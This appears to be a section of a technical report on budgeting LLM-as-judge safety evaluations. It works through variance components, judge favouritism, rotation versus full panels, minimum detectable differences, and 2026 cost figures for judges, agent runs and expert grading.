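Anand then asked whether the papers that disclosed more also made sounder claims. Of the 60 rating-scale improvements, 35 came from papers that reported both the judge and the number of cases, and 40% of these exceeded the MT-Bench floor, compared with 24% of the other 25. Anand considers this contrast trustworthy because the same floor applies to both groups. But the difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 12, so it isn't significant. Samples of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 33 points or more.

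## One budget worked through under three price regimes

In this illustrative example, an evaluator compares two systems on a safety score from 0 to 100, and a five-point difference would decide which one to release. The system-by-case variance is 400 and the residual variance (the three-way interaction plus scoring noise) is 300. The system-by-judge variance, or favouritism, is 9, so a judge typically favours or penalises a given system by about three points.

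The evaluator faces one of three price lists:

- **$1 cases.** The budget is $1,000. A case costs $1, including the system's answer, and each judge's score costs $0.10.
- **$50 agent runs.** The budget is $5,000. A run costs $50 and each score costs $0.50.
- **Expert grading.** The budget is $5,000. A case costs $0.02 and each grade costs $5. The example assumes that experts hardly favour particular systems, so the system-by-judge variance is only 0.1.

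Budgets and prices are per system, so the whole comparison costs twice as much. Both systems face the same cases and the same judges.

### The arithmetic

With one judge, a $1 case costs $1.10 in total, so $1,000 pays for 909 cases. The error variance of one system's average is 400/909 + 9 + 300/909, or 9.77. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2 × 9.77), or 12.4 points. The table repeats this calculation for the other designs.

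| Prices and design | Cases | System-by-case | System-by-judge | Residual | Error variance | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 cases, one judge | 909 | 0.44 | 9.00 | 0.33 | 9.77 | 12.4 |
| $1 cases, 15 judges on each | 400 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 5.1 |
| $1 cases, 15 judges in rotation | 909 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.37 | 4.6 |
| $50 runs, one judge | 99 | 4.04 | 9.00 | 3.03 | 16.07 | 15.9 |
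| $50 runs, ten judges in rotation | 99 | 4.04 | 0.90 | 3.03 | 7.97 | 11.2 |
| $50 runs, ten judges on each | 90 | 4.44 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 5.68 | 9.4 |
| Expert grading, one grade each | 996 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| Expert grading, two grades each | 499 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 4.3 |

For $1 cases, the evaluator should rotate the judges. A single judge's favouritism makes up 92% of the error variance, so ten times the budget would lower the detectable difference only from 12.4 points to 11.9. Rotating 15 judges costs no more than using one and makes a five-point difference detectable. Having all 15 grade every case leaves money for 509 fewer cases, and the detectable difference stays slightly above five points. Rotating the 15 judges so that three grade each case does slightly better than either, with 769 cases and a detectable difference of 4.4 points.

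When each run costs $50, all ten judges should grade every run, because the nine extra scores add $4.50 per run and remove most of the residual error. But no design in the table can detect a five-point difference. Even with perfect scoring, the smallest difference that 100 runs could detect is 7.9 points, because the system-by-case variance remains. With ten judges on each run, detecting a five-point difference takes 620 runs and $34,100 per system. An evaluator with $5,000 should either look for larger differences or find cheaper runs.

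With expert graders, each answer should get one grade. A second grade costs 250 times as much as a new case and halves the number of cases the evaluator can afford.

### Where the decisions flip

Favouritism, the system-by-judge variance, is the hardest of the three variances to estimate, so the next table varies it. The first three columns of figures give the detectable difference when this variance is 0, 1 and 9. The last column gives the largest variance at which the design can still detect a five-point difference.

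| Prices and design | 0 | 1 | 9 | Limit for five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 cases, one judge on 909 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 0.82 |
| $1 cases, 15 judges on each of 400 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| $1 cases, 15 judges in rotation over 909 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 12.4 |
| $50 runs, one judge on 99 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 15.9 | none |
| $50 runs, ten judges in rotation over 99 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 11.2 | none |
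| $50 runs, ten judges on each of 90 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 | none |
| Expert grading, one expert on 996 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 0.89 |
| Expert grading, two experts on each of 499 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 0.98 |
| Expert grading, two experts sharing 996 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 1.8 |

When each case costs $1, one judge on 909 cases beats 15 judges on 400 only if the system-by-judge variance is below 0.30, which corresponds to a typical bias of about half a point. The assumed variance is 30 times that limit, so a rough estimate of the variance is enough to rule out the single judge. Rotation beats the single judge whenever this variance is above zero.

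The choice between rotation and a full panel depends on prices. With these variances, having all J judges grade every case is better once a case costs more than 1.33 × J scores, or 20 scores for 15 judges. At $1 per case and $0.10 per score, a case costs only ten scores, so rotation is better. The full panel would be better if a score cost less than $0.05. At $0.01 per score, the full panel could grade 869 cases and detect a difference of 4.1 points, compared with 4.5 points for rotation over 990 cases.

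When runs cost $50 each, the full panel is the better choice even if favouritism is zero, because the residual alone is enough to justify nine scores per run. Rotation would be better only if a run cost less than about $6.70.

With expert graders, having two experts grade each of 499 cases is better than having one expert grade all 996 once the system-by-judge variance exceeds 0.80. But splitting the 996 cases between the two experts is then better still, at the same price. A second grade on the same answer is worthwhile only if a case costs more than 2.7 times as much as a grade.

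The assumed variance of 0.1 for experts may be far too low. On the SummEval summaries, the three experts showed more favouritism than the LLM judges, relative to the spread of the systems. If experts had a variance of 9, as the LLM judges do, the smallest difference a single expert grading everything could detect would be 12.3 points, about the same as for a single LLM judge on $1 cases. Sharing the grading among five experts would lower the smallest detectable difference to 6.3 points.

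### Correlated judges and a shared bias

Detecting a five-point difference with $1 cases requires at least 11 independent judges. If the 15 judges' preferences had a correlation of only 0.03, they would be equivalent to fewer than 11 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.4, they would be equivalent to 2.3, and the smallest difference rotation could detect would rise from 4.6 points to 8.6. Even with unlimited cases and judges, the smallest detectable difference at that correlation would be 7.5 points.

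Rotation would remain the better choice, since a single judge can detect only differences of at least 12.4 points, but the evaluator could no longer expect to detect a five-point difference. Reducing favouritism would then help more than adding similar judges. If better scoring instructions halved each judge's typical bias to 1.5 points, three independent judges in rotation could detect a difference as small as 4.9 points.

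For the $50 runs, the same correlation raises the full panel's detectable difference from 9.4 points to 11.8. That is still smaller than the 13.3 points for rotation and the 15.9 for one judge.

None of these figures account for a bias that all the judges share, and such a bias does more damage when the design is more precise. Suppose the two systems are equally safe but every judge favours one of them by three points. With one judge, the evaluator would declare a significant difference about 10% of the time. With 15 judges in rotation, the evaluator would do so 44% of the time, because the error bar is narrower but still centred on the wrong value.

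Calibration labels can reveal such a bias, but detecting a small bias is expensive. If expert grades have the same residual variance as judge scores, the difference between the expert grade and the judge score on one answer has a variance of 600. Detecting a three-point bias with 80% probability then takes about 1,050 labels per system, or $5,200 at $5 each. That is five times the budget for the $1 cases, and slightly more than having experts grade the whole evaluation. Detecting a ten-point bias takes only about 94 labels, or $470.

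### What a judge's score costs now

Short verdicts cost much less than the $0.10 in the example. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured fees per 1,000 verdicts of $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, $0.39 for GPT-4.1 mini and $0.044 for JEV, a specialised service that returns label probabilities and no text. The judges gave no explanations, which kept the fees down.

A judge that explains its judgments uses more output tokens. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) describes a typical call as about 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices for Fable as OpenAI does for Astra. A typical call costs about four cents with Astra or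 Fable and one cent with Sol. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, as most evaluations can.

Scoring an answer costs more when the rubric has more criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), checking 1,000 response-criterion pairs cost between $0.01 and $4.11, depending on the judge. With ten criteria, the most expensive judge would cost about four cents per answer.

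Long transcripts do too. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) collected 211,386 judge responses on agent records for about $288, or 0.14 cents each, using open-weight models. The average input was about 7,600 tokens, which would cost six cents to process with Astra. The $0.50 assumed for agent runs would cover an Astra verdict on a transcript of about 60,000 tokens. Scoring that transcript a second time could cost only about four cents, because OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal rate for recently cached input, but it would reduce only scoring noise.

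The cheapest judge often saves too little money to justify its lower accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small model Haiku 5.5 cost at most $0.29 per 1,000 judgments and was right on 69.9% of JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct verdicts. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 per 1,000 and was right on 93.4%. Choosing the better judge adds less than 1% to the bill for a $1 case, but about a third to the bill for a two-cent chat reply.

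When test cases are cheap, a judge's confidence can help decide which verdicts to send to a more expensive judge. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, this combination was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra alone and cost 41% as much. It saved about 0.7 cents per verdict, which matters for a million chat replies but not for a thousand agent runs.

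### What cases and expert grades cost now

Most agent runs cost far less than $50. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median costs per task on seven benchmarks, from $0.18 for programming contest problems to $3.26 for SWE-bench Verified, where the most expensive agent cost $32. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), the median run on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost between $0.44 and $2.47, depending on the model. The model with the cheapest runs had the highest price per token, so an evaluator should estimate run costs from a pilot, not a price list.

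Some safety evaluations do reach $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest attempt took over five hours and an estimated $50 of computing. That estimate doesn't include building the network, which the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as having no intentionally planted way in. All 12 attempts were on the same network, so they count as one test case.

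Writing cases can cost more than running them. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test of how embodied agents reason about what others know, generating one benchmark-quality task cost $1 to $10 because the pipeline rejected most candidates. Running it once cost $0.002 to $0.26. If two systems share the tasks, each system's share of the writing cost is $0.50 to $5 per task, comparable to the $1 cases. If 100 systems share them, it is $0.01 to $0.10.

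*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents leak private information, is unusual in reporting the cost of both running the systems and judging them. Its 6,480 runs cost $1,156, or about $0.18 each, and judging them cost $393, or about $0.06 each. The judges made 85% of the model calls but accounted for only a quarter of the total cost. A run with GPT-6 Astra cost about ten times as much as judging it, the same ratio as for the $1 cases, while a run with Kimi K2.5 cost less than judging it.

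Expert grades rarely cost as little as $5. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires experts to evaluate AI, advertises an average rate of $86 an hour. At that rate, $5 pays for three and a half minutes, enough to read a short chat reply. *Metric Match* (2026) reports rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, at which $5 buys 36 seconds.

Complex work takes much longer to grade. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour per comparison. At $86 per grade, $5,000 would buy 58 grades and detect only differences of 13.8 points or more, even with the low favouritism assumed for experts. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but the grader agreed with them less often on answers from OpenAI's own stronger models. Using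 it to compare those models with a competitor's would therefore risk favouritism.

The next table combines the example's variances with these prices. The chat rows assume a 500-token reply from GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column gives the best number of different judges to use on each case when they are drawn in turn from a larger panel.

| Evaluation | Case | Score | Case price ÷ score price | Judges per case |
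|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, typical call to GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.02 | $0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| PiSAs, average of all systems | $0.18 | $0.06 | 3 | 2 |
| PiSAs, GPT-6 Astra as the system | $0.61 | $0.06 | 10 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified run, judge reads 60,000 tokens | $3.26 | $0.50 | 7 | 2 |
| Network attack, judge reads 60,000 tokens | $50 | $0.50 | 100 | 9 |
| Network attack, judge reads 500,000 tokens | $50 | $4 | 12 | 3 |
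| Chat reply, expert grade | $0.02 | $5 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Network attack, one hour of an expert's time | $50 | $86 | 0.6 | 1 |

Most of these LLM-judged evaluations are closer to the $1 cases than to the $50 runs. Expensive runs tend to produce long transcripts, so they also cost more to score. Using nine judges per run makes sense only if each judge can score it from a short part of the transcript.

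When runs are expensive, the evaluator can also select which tasks to run. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across the tests, the best selections still put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark, though the pairs they got wrong may well be the close ones. These selections predicted the agents' actual scores much less well, so this method is suited to comparing agents but not to checking whether an agent meets a fixed safety limit.

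Chat replies are now so cheap to test that favouritism is almost the only error left. At three cents for a reply and a verdict, $1,000 pays for over 30,000 cases, if the evaluator can find that many distinct prompts. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference would be 11.9 points, barely better than the 12.0 points for $100. With fifteen independent judges in rotation, it would be 3.1 points.
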